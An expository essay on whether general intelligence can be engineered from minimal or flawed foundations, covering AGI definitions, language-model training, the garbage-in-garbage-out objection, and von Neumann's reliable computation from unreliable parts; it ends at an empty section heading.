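# Can general intelligence be engineered from minimal or flawed foundations?

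## What the question asks, and how a learning machine is built

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it to a considerable degree. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to give it to machines since the 1950s, and many of them now call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

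People disagree about whether anyone can build such a machine on purpose from poor materials. Computer chips occasionally fail, the text used to train language models is full of mistakes, a new neural network starts with random numbers, and nobody has a complete theory of how intelligence works. Some people hold that good engineering can get around all of these problems. Others hold that a system's results cannot be better than its inputs (the poor-input objection) or, in a milder form, that the materials now in use are too poor.

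### Four kinds of foundation

A system's foundation is whatever its makers start from, and the word covers four different things.

Components are the physical parts, such as transistors and memory cells in a computer or neurons in a brain, and the basic operations they carry out. A poor component gives occasional wrong outputs or stops working.

Starting knowledge is what a system has before it learns anything. It includes the facts and rules its designers put in and its inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. Alan Turing guessed in 1950 that a child's brain starts out like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes this guess and disagrees. He cites research in developmental psychology suggesting that infants start out assuming that objects hold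 together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers and spatial relations behave in certain ways.

Data are the examples a system learns from, and training signals are the labels, scores or rewards that mark its attempts as good or bad.

Designers' understanding is what the builders know about intelligence. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, wrote in a 1958 passage that Chollet quotes that if nobody could reduce skilled work to an exact science, the alternative was a machine that "can do things without being told precisely how".

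An argument about one of these four seldom applies to the others. For instance, proof that a computer can tolerate faulty chips has no bearing on whether it can learn chemistry from textbooks with wrong formulas.

A foundation can also be poor because it is minimal or because it is flawed. A program that starts in a random state with only the rules of chess has a minimal foundation, which contains very little but nothing false. A collection of a million photographs with the wrong label on every tenth one is a flawed foundation, because it contains a great deal of information but also 100,000 errors. The text of the web is also flawed and far from minimal. A learner with a minimal foundation has to get the missing information from somewhere, such as practice or calculation. If the foundation is flawed, the information may all be there, but the learner has to keep the errors from spoiling it.

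### What counts as general intelligence

No definition of general intelligence has won general acceptance, and the choice of one can settle the question before any evidence comes in.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed the definitions that psychologists had given and distilled them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this exact. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment returns observations and a reward between 0 and 1. In their simplest example the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, two becomes the better guess, and an agent that began with no idea of the bias can discover this from its results. The agent's intelligence is its expected success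 over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that no system with finite resources can do well across such a vast set. If general intelligence required that, it could not be engineered from any foundation, good or bad, and humans would not have it either. The objection is weaker if the formula measures degrees of intelligence without setting a threshold for it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the formula this way to define "progress" in AI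 formally.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how hard those tasks are to generalise to. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a builder can produce almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at the same unfamiliar puzzles, one after ten examples of each kind and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent. On this definition, a minimal foundation doesn't count against a system, since a system that reaches the same skill from less scores higher. The AI researcher Pei Wang goes further and makes a poor starting position part of the definition. Bergmann and Downie quote him as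 defining intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weight them equally, and test machines with tasks adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has learned from recent experience, and under this definition strength in mathematics cannot make up for that. Later models have overtaken these two. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar profile of ten faculties, with a broad sample of adults as the comparison, and they judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever the mechanism.

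That last choice matters because a definition that required human-like inner workings would rule out many minimal or strange foundations by wording alone. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) mention a possible reason to avoid such a requirement, which is that whether human-like results need human-like processes is an empirical question and should not be settled by definition.

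The charter of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet this definition with an enormous stock of data and little ability to learn anything new, but Chollet would rate its intelligence low.

Such splits occur in practice. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 already had general intelligence because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim, if one accepted the choice of tasks. The definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues did not support it, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers on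 a large scale. Aguilera Briones selected and graded the definitions alone, and another assessor might grade some of them differently. The conflict would probably remain, because the definitions measure different things.

The same split appeared when executives claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Musser reports two opposing views of language models in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that machines became general once they had language, because people could then ask them for an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, a long-standing AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and would still learn and reason better. He objects more to how much text the models learn from than to their results.

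A definition of general intelligence that requires both performing well across many tasks and learning unfamiliar ones draws on both camps. It doesn't specify how a system must acquire these abilities, so how good the foundation needs to be remains an empirical question.

### What counts as engineering

The question is about engineering, in which people choose a goal, assemble materials and a procedure to reach it, measure the outcome, and can repeat the process. This excludes lucky accidents, which nobody intended or can repeat. It also excludes biological evolution, which had no designer or plan. If evolution counted, the answer would be yes, because it produced general intelligence from simple chemistry.

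Engineering can involve chance. Someone who generates thousands of random designs and keeps those that score best on a test is still engineering, because they chose the test to serve a purpose. The builders also do not have to understand the finished machine.

It is harder to say whether abilities that surprise their builders were engineered. Musser describes how Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived because language models could do things they weren't directly trained to do. If one team found such an ability by accident and could never reproduce it, that would be luck, but a method that gives other teams the same ability is engineering, even if nobody can explain why it works.

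### How a learning machine is built

Most of the systems in the present debate are large language models: neural networks that learn to predict text and then, usually, go through further training to make them useful. A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Large models have billions of them or more. The network takes in a passage of text as a series of numbers, multiplies and adds these with its parameters through many layers, and gives out a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

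Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are worthless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the network gives each word a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. The designers have chosen the shape of the formula, which gives the network its inductive bias, but have not put in any facts about the world.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For next-word prediction, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The untrained network, which gives the next word a probability of 1 in 50,000, starts at about 10.8.

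Gradient descent is the method for lowering the loss. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)² and the single parameter w starts at 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, w moves up by 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The slope is now −4.8, so the next step takes w to 1.08 and the loss falls to about 3.7. Repeated steps can bring w as close to 3 as needed, although the procedure is never instructed to set w to 3. A real network adjusts all its parameters at once. It estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time, so each step is somewhat wrong and only the average direction is right.

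Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The builders gather a large amount of text, mostly from the web, books and computer code, and train the model on it by gradient descent, passage by passage. Nobody has to label anything, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. As Musser notes, predicting that word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To predict what follows "17 × 6 =", a model must either have seen the answer or be able to multiply. But training favors predictions that match what people wrote, and people write false things. A model that predicted the text perfectly would reproduce common mistakes as often as they occur in it.

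After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Suppose the model writes sixteen solutions to a mathematics problem, and a procedure called a verifier checks the answers and accepts three. The update makes the words in those three solutions more probable and the words in the other thirteen less probable. This training requires a problem and a way to check answers, but no human solution to copy. Where no verifier exists, as with the quality of an essay, people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Any bias in those people's judgement then enters the training signal.

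### From probabilities to an answer

A trained model still gives out only probabilities, and a program has to pick a word from them, add it to the text and run the model again for the next one. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the pick is. The program raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has read many texts by people who disagree about the capital of Australia, and that it gives these probabilities for the next word after "The capital of Australia is":

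| Next word | Low temperature (T = 0.2) | Unchanged (T = 1) | High temperature (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 97.0% | 60% | 47.3% |
| Sydney | 3.0% | 30% | 33.4% |
| Melbourne | 0.01% | 10% | 19.3% |

At a temperature of 1, the model gives the wrong city four times in ten, the same error rate as its sources. At a temperature of 2, it is wrong more often than right. At 0.2, it is wrong about three times in a hundred, and as the temperature approaches zero, it outputs Canberra every time. The parameters are the same in all three columns, so the gain in accuracy required no new data or further training. Lowering the temperature helped only because Canberra was the most common answer in the sources. If most of the writers had thought the capital was Sydney, a low temperature would have made the wrong answer almost certain.

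## The objection that good results cannot come from poor inputs

Under an old rule, a result cannot be better than what went into it. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital more reliably than the texts it learned from breaks this rule. Philosophers held a version of the rule long before people began applying it to calculating machines in the nineteenth century. People have used it to make several different claims, some of which are true.

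### Where the objection comes from

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that nobody finished building. He recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether an earlier machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. He could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question". The answer to the literal question is no. If a user means to multiply 7 by 8 but enters 7 and 9, a good machine gives 63, because it cannot detect what the user meant.

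Babbage's own design could nevertheless catch some wrong inputs. His *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864) gives the example of a calculation that requires the logarithm of 2303. The engine would stop and ring a bell, and an attendant would fetch a card carrying both the number and its logarithm. The engine would then subtract the number on the card from 2303. If the difference was not zero, it would ring a louder bell and show the words "Wrong tabular number". This check was possible because each card carried the number as well as the logarithm needed for the calculation. A card with the right number and a wrong logarithm would have passed, but Babbage expected no such cards because the engine would calculate and punch them itself.

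The slogan "garbage in, garbage out" came a century later. The earliest example in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper of November 1957, in which an Army programmer, William Mellin, explained that a sloppily programmed problem gives a wrong answer because the machine cannot correct the programmer's mistakes. His complaint was about programs, but by October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the slogan for the quality of the information that people fed into a computer. In July of that year, according to *GIGO (1961)*, a posting on a linguists' mailing list, Vice Admiral John Hayward had extended it to people: "The system is only as good as the men who operate it." Word Histories also reprints a letter of December 1961 from W. E. Patton, who thought that data processing staff were using the slogan to defend themselves, when a proper system would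 include controls to secure the right results. Babbage's louder bell was a control of this kind.

Ada Lovelace, who published notes on the Analytical Engine in the 1840s, gave the objection its best-known form. As Turing (1950) quotes her, the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Her notes give the example of calculating the Bernoulli numbers, step by step. One division in the published table is upside down, so a modern computer that follows the table exactly gets the wrong answer.

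The most general statement of the objection is older still, and comes from René Descartes. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), he took it as obvious that an "efficient and total cause" must have at least as much reality as its effect, since the effect can get its reality from nowhere else. Philosophers call this the causal adequacy principle. Descartes used it to argue for God. He reasoned that because he was not perfect, something greater than himself must have caused his idea of a perfect being. The same intuition lay behind Robert MacKenzie's attack on Darwin in the 1860s.

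Descartes's principle is a weak argument against engineers for two reasons. First, by "reality" he meant a degree of being, not skill or accuracy. An infinite being has more of it than a finite one, and a thing has more than its color or shape. Second, the principle concerns the total cause. An acorn is much smaller and simpler than an oak, but the total cause of the oak includes soil, water, air and decades of sunlight. People who apply the principle to a machine usually pick one conspicuous input, such as the training data, and treat it as the total cause.

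### The argument, premise by premise

The objection takes a different form depending on which input is supposed to set the limit.

| | Data | Maker | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | A system's output depends entirely on its data. | A machine does only what its maker designed it to do. | A product consists entirely of its material. |
| Second premise | Processing cannot put anything into the output that was not in the data. | A maker cannot design an ability that he lacks. | A whole cannot have a good quality that its material lacks. |
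| Conclusion | Poor data give equally poor output. | No machine is better than its maker. | Nothing good comes from poor material. |

Each argument looks sound only while certain words keep the same meaning from line to line, and they do not.

When the argument is applied to data, its second premise is about information, but its conclusion is about the number of errors in the output. The premise resembles the data processing inequality, a theorem under which no processing of data can add information about whatever the data describe. Suppose a shop's ledger has a hundred rows, each with a quantity, a unit price and a total, and the clerk got ten of the totals wrong. A program that multiplies quantity by price produces a hundred correct totals. It adds no information, because the quantities and prices already determined the totals, but it removes every error. If the clerk had also left out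 the prices in those ten rows, no program could have recovered the correct totals from the ledger. The conclusion covers both ledgers, since both are "poor", but the premise supports it only for the ledger with missing prices.

The argument about makers fails at the phrase "what its maker designed it to do". A machine follows the rules its maker gave it, but this does not mean the maker foresaw every result of those rules, which the conclusion requires. The second premise is also false on any plain reading, since Babbage expected his engine to multiply two fifty-figure numbers in a minute, which he could not do himself. A defender can reply that this is only speed, and that a person with enough paper and patience could take the same steps. But then "better" no longer means faster or more accurate. It means something like originality, and the defender still has to explain how anyone could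 recognize that without first checking whether a person or a machine did the work.

The argument about material holds for weight, since a purse weighs exactly what its thread and fittings weigh. But many other qualities come from how the parts are arranged. For example, no single transistor can add two numbers, while a few dozen can if connected properly. Good parts can also produce bad results. Turing distinguished an "error of functioning", which is a mechanical or electrical fault, from an "error of conclusion", which is a false statement in the output. A machine in perfect working order could make an error of conclusion by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

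### A silk purse from sows' ears

In 1921 the American industrialist Arthur D. Little set out to disprove the saying that nobody can make a silk purse out of a sow's ear. According to the Smithsonian Institution's *A Silk Purse From a Sow's Ear*, a meat-packer supplied him with glue made from the skin and gristle of sows' ears. He had it filtered and forced through a spinneret, a nozzle with fine holes, into a mixture of formaldehyde and acetone. Sixteen streams came out, hardened and joined into a single fiber. Little soaked the fiber in dyed glycerin, wove it on a handloom and made the cloth into a purse ten inches long.

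The accounts differ on quantities. The Smithsonian Institution says the chemists used roughly one ear's worth of glue, while Marcott, in *If You Don't Want a Mess*, an article for alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that Little's chemists made two purses and used a hundred pounds of ears. Both may be right, since the meat-packer may have needed a large batch of ears to make any glue at all.

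Marcott is right to put the word "silk" in quotation marks, because gelatin thread differs from silk in origin and chemistry. Glue of this kind is mostly gelatin, a protein that people get by boiling skin and gristle. Silk is a protein too, and a silkworm also pushes it out as a liquid that hardens into thread. But the protein in silk is fibroin, whose chains pack tightly together and make the thread strong. Gelatin thread is closer to silk in appearance and use, much like the rayon that shops sold as "artificial silk" in the 1920s.

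Someone who insists on the chemistry of silk can keep the saying true, but only by definition. If only thread from a silkworm or spider counts as silk, then no pig can supply any, but that gives no reason to expect thread from pigs to be weak or ugly.

A fairer objection is that Little used not only ears but also formaldehyde, acetone, glycerin, metal, and a chemist's knowledge of how to turn glue into fiber. The purse therefore refutes the claim that poor material always makes a poor product, but something else may still have to make up for what the material lacks. The purse's elegance also does not show that gelatin thread could withstand years of wear as silk can.

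### Flat surfaces from uneven plates

Precision seems to be a harder case, but metalworkers can make flat surfaces from three uneven metal plates, without a flat surface to copy. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted this three-plate method in the nineteenth century. An accurate tool seems to need a more accurate tool to make it, but if that were always so, nobody could ever have made the first accurate one.

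The worker spreads a thin film of dye on one plate, lays another face down on it and slides it slightly. Dye rubs off where the plates touch, marking the high spots. The worker scrapes these down and repeats the test until the dye comes off evenly, which means the two surfaces fit.

Two plates are not enough, because surfaces can fit without being flat. If plate A has a hollow 0.02 mm deep in the middle and plate B has a bulge of 0.02 mm, they fit perfectly. Let *a* and *b* stand for the heights of the bulges, with a hollow counting as negative. All that the dye test can establish is that

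a + b = 0

and any hollow satisfies this if the other plate has a matching bulge. More rubbing of A against B will not expose the fault.

A third plate, C, exposes it. If the worker scrapes C to fit the hollow in A, C gets a bulge of 0.02 mm as well. B and C now both bulge, so they touch only in the middle, rock against each other and leave a gap of 0.04 mm at the edges. The worker scrapes both down by about the same amount until they fit. Perhaps this leaves B with a bulge of 0.003 mm and C with a hollow of 0.003 mm. Fitting A to B then gives A a hollow of 0.003 mm, A and C turn out not to fit, and another round makes the error smaller again. The process can end only when all three pairs fit:

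a + b = 0,  b + c = 0,  c + a = 0

The first two equations give a = −b = c. The third then becomes 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero.

Plates that fit one another may still not be flat, because plates can twist as well as bulge. Three plates that all have the same pair of opposite corners raised can fit one another in one position. If the worker gives one plate a quarter turn, the raised corners meet and the plates no longer fit, so a careful worker repeats the tests with the plates at different angles.

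None of the three plates was flat to begin with, and neither the dye nor the scraper contained a pattern of flatness. The flatness came from removing metal wherever two surfaces didn't match, and from the geometric fact that only flat surfaces fit in every pairing and at every angle. Two plates are not enough, because A and B can fit each other perfectly when neither is flat. The plates must also be stiff, and the worker cannot correct an error too small for the dye to show. Within these limits, the plates end up better than they started in the very respect in which they were poor.

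### Machines that outdo their makers

The makers of the purse and the plates knew what they wanted and how to get it, whereas Lovelace's objection concerns makers who do not already have the answer.

Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark described the machines she knew and did not rule out others that might think for themselves. He adds an argument that he thinks probably never occurred to her or Babbage. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have been programmed to imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

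Turing also considers two rewordings of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asks how anyone can be certain that his own original work did not simply grow from what his teachers taught him. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answers that machines often surprise him, usually because he was careless in working out what to expect. His best point is that people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. In reality, working out consequences takes effort and can give people answers they did not have.

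Turing gives the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer who doesn't know the answer but knows how to recognize it can have a machine try 51, then 52, and so on, until it stops at 81. The answer was implicit in the question, but every theorem in mathematics is implicit in the same way, and people still give mathematicians credit for proving them.

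Turing expected the objection to look weakest for machines that learn, since the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He also compared minds to atomic piles. The disturbance from a neutron entering a small pile dies away, but in a pile above a critical size it grows. He suggested that most human minds produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few turn a single idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He called this one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

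In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) answers an imagined critic who argues that a machine can do no more than its designer, because it "can select only what he has made it to select". Ashby supposes that medieval engineers reasoned the same way about strength, since no lever or pulley gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker can keep a whole factory running, because the coal he lifts into the furnace releases much more energy than he uses to lift it. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but he controls far more of it than his muscles supply.

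Ashby proposed to amplify choice in the same way. He regarded producing ideas as easy. By his calculation, the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimeter of air spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is selecting the true equation from the false ones, and a designer can build a device to do that. In Ashby's everyday example, a man chooses between two plumbers, which takes one bit of selection, and asks his secretary to telephone the one he chose. The secretary finds the right number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The man therefore gets more selection than he supplied. The example's weakness is that the extra selection depends on someone having already put the plumber's number in the directory.

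Four years earlier, Ashby had asked in a paper whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. In one sense the answer was already clear. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950) said that a chess program might well defeat the person who designed it, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program later beat Samuel. But Ashby was asking more generally whether a thing can show more design than its designer put into it. The traditional argument from design for the existence of God assumes that it cannot. Ashby held that a machine can, if its designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience. Suppose a machine plays thousands of games with randomly varied methods and keeps the ones that win. The designer supplied the rule for keeping methods, but the information about which ones to keep came from the games. Ashby therefore considered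 the machine's true designer to be the person together with the environment.

This answer accepts Descartes' principle as a claim about total causes but rejects the conclusion that a machine cannot outdo its maker. Selection can still take a very long time, however. Ashby calculated that if ten white and ten black chess pieces have six moves each, a machine that tried a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side. He expected most real problems to be easier because they can be split into parts that can be solved separately. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100^1000 combinations, but if each component can be tested separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one per second. A machine can outdo its maker by selection only if there is a usable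 test and the search is short enough to finish.

In a 1949 lecture published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), John von Neumann considered the same problem for machines that build other machines. His colleague Arthur Burks reconstructed the lecture from a poor transcript and listeners' notes. Von Neumann observed that two opposite conclusions both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, so complexity should fall with each generation. But living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over time they have produced descendants far more complicated than themselves.

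He resolved the conflict by proposing a minimum number of parts below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. A machine above that threshold can, if its parts are arranged properly, build machines at least as complex as itself. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, summarizes the idea as a critical size and describes a machine that can copy itself. It has a general constructor, which can build whatever a set of instructions describes, and a duplicator, which gives the new machine its own copy of the instructions. Because the duplicator copies the instructions symbol by symbol without interpreting them, they don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an endless series of nested descriptions.

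The argument is less secure for improvement than for copying. If someone adds an extra part to the instructions, the constructor will build a machine with more parts than it has, so greater complexity is easy to achieve if it means only having more parts. But something has to supply the plan for the extra part. In evolution, random changes supply new plans and the environment weeds out the bad ones, as in Ashby's chess machine. Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, admitted that he had no good estimate, and warned that the idea would remain vague until someone defined complexity properly. His argument removes a supposed impossibility but does not show how to build a machine that is more intelligent than its builder.

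### The claims that remain

As a rule about every input and every kind of result, the poor-input objection is false, and three flat plates are enough to refute it. Three narrower claims are compatible with all of these cases, and any of them might still defeat an attempt to build general intelligence from poor materials:

- Some errors do not cancel. A worker with only two plates can finish with two matching curves, and a model whose sources mostly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will repeat their mistake. The claim to test is that the errors in real components and data are like this, shared or leaning the same way, so that combining or comparing sources leaves them in place.
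- Some information was never there. No program can restore prices that the clerk did not write down. Turing noted a similar limit on teaching: if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. The claim to test is that the data and signals now in use lack something that general intelligence needs, and that a machine cannot get it by calculation or experience.
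- The builders may not understand enough. They can do without the answer if they can recognize it, but Ashby's designer still had to specify what counted as success and keep the search to a manageable length. The claim to test is that people who have no theory of intelligence cannot do this for intelligence itself.

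## Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Components are the easiest place to study whether errors cancel, because engineers can count a component's faults and calculate the effect of connecting many components. The basic method is redundancy, in which several parts do the same job and the machine uses the majority result.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about groups that decide by majority vote. Suppose three jurors each have a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, and their errors are independent, so that one juror's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single juror. A majority of five such jurors is right 83.7% of the time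 and a majority of eleven 92.2%, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. A language model that picks the most common answer in its training texts can benefit in the same way.

The theorem assumes that each juror is right more than half the time and that the jurors' errors are independent. If three jurors are each right only 40% of the time, their majority verdict is right just 35.2% of the time. Independence is much harder to arrange than accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they heard the same witnesses, share the same assumptions or sat in the same hot room.

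Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of trials, and each juror is right 80% of the time in those trials. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Each juror is right in 70% of all trials, but a majority of three is right in 76.0%, instead of the 78.4% expected if the jurors were independent. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%, because extra jurors make the wrong verdict more likely when the evidence is misleading. For this kind of reason, the encyclopedia rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

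### Voting with faulty gates

A computer consists of gates, small circuits that take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. Von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, describe a machine in which every gate gives the wrong output with a fixed probability e.

Even a small error probability e is serious if nothing corrects the errors. Von Neumann's first example is a simple memory, a gate whose output feeds back into its own input, so once it is on, it should stay on. The chance that it is still on after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^s. With e at 0.5%, this is 68% after 100 cycles and 50.3% after 500, hardly better than chance.

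His remedy uses the "majority organ", a gate with three inputs that gives out whichever value at least two of them have. An engineer can feed it three copies of the same signal. The arithmetic is the same as for the jury, except that the gate that counts the votes can fail too. If each copy is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³, or 3a² − 2a³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Together these give

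m(a) = e + (1 − 2e)(3a² − 2a³)

Suppose the copies are wrong 10% of the time, so that 3a² − 2a³ = 0.028. With a fault rate of 0.5%, the output is wrong with probability 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.028 = 0.033, which is a large improvement. With a fault rate of 20%, the result is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.028 = 0.217, which is worse than the inputs. The engineer can then feed three independent outputs of this kind into another majority gate, and so on:

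| Rounds of voting | Error with gates that fail 0.5% of the time | Error with gates that fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.27% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 0.81% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 0.52% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 0.51% | 47.4% |

With the better gates, the error rate settles just above the fault rate of a single gate. It cannot go lower, because the last gate can always fail. With the worse gates, each round adds more errors than it removes, and the error rate rises slowly toward 50%, where the output carries no information about the input.

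### The limit of one in six

The dividing line between these two cases is a fault rate, e, of exactly 1/6 (about 16.7%). When a signal is almost lost, its error rate is slightly below one half. A perfect majority vote strengthens the signal by multiplying the error rate's distance from one half by about 1.5, while the gate's own faults weaken it by multiplying that distance by 1 − 2e. The signal can recover only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, which requires e to be less than 1/6.

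This calculation shows that majority gates fail above the limit. Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that no other three-input gate can do better. Their result applies to formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. If the fault rate is 1/6 or more, the error rate on some functions approaches one half as the number of inputs grows. If the fault rate is below 1/6, a formula can compute any function of 0s and 1s, however complicated, with an error rate that stays below some fixed level under one half.

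The second half of this result assumes that every gate fails at exactly the same known rate. If engineers know only that the rate is no higher than e, the limit on e lies between 8.4% and 16.7%. Gates with more inputs can tolerate more faults. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for formulas built from gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

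### Bundles of lines

Repeated voting on single wires has two drawbacks. The answer can never be more reliable than the last gate, and the method needs an enormous number of gates. Von Neumann's first construction roughly triples the number of gates for each step of the calculation. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many gates, a factor he estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

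His second construction, called multiplexing, avoids both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal. The bundle counts as on if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as off if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. Since the output no longer depends on any single gate, the machine can be far more reliable than its gates.

Each operation has two stages. In the first, an "executive organ" does the calculation with N parallel gates, each taking one wire from every incoming bundle. This stage can spread errors. In von Neumann's example, majority gates combine three bundles of five wires. Two bundles should be on but have one dead wire each, and the third is off. If the dead wires are in different positions, only three of the five output wires come on, so the error rate rises from 20% in each of the two bundles to 40% in the output.

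The second stage is a "restoring organ", which removes errors without doing any further calculation. In the version with majority gates, it splits each wire into three, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in threes into a new row of gates. If the new gates make no errors, a fraction α of wrong wires becomes about 3α² − 2α³, as in the jury. A bundle with 21.2% of its wires wrong comes out with about 11.6% wrong.

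Von Neumann did the full calculation for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and are enough to build any other logical function. In his scheme, no bundle of wires is large enough to make operations reliable if the gates' fault rate is 1.07% or more. At a fault rate of 0.5%, an operation malfunctions about 2.7 times in 100 with bundles of 1,000 wires, and about 1.6 times in 10 billion with bundles of 10,000. A later editor recalculated these figures from von Neumann's formula and got 3.0 in 100 and 2.9 in 10 billion, which hardly affects the conclusion.

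The 1.07% limit is specific to this scheme. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists later results, including a limit of about 8.9% for formulas made of the same two-input gates.

To estimate how many extra parts reliability would require, von Neumann imagined a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. In eight hours the tubes operate about 14 trillion times. To run for eight hours between errors, the machine would need bundles of 14,000 wires, so 2,500 tubes would become 35 million, or about three times that many with the restoring stages included. He thought this impractical with the technology of his day. But bundles only a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. As Tan and colleagues explain, the duplication needed for each gate grows only with the logarithm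 of the computation's size.

### Noisy neurons and quantum computers

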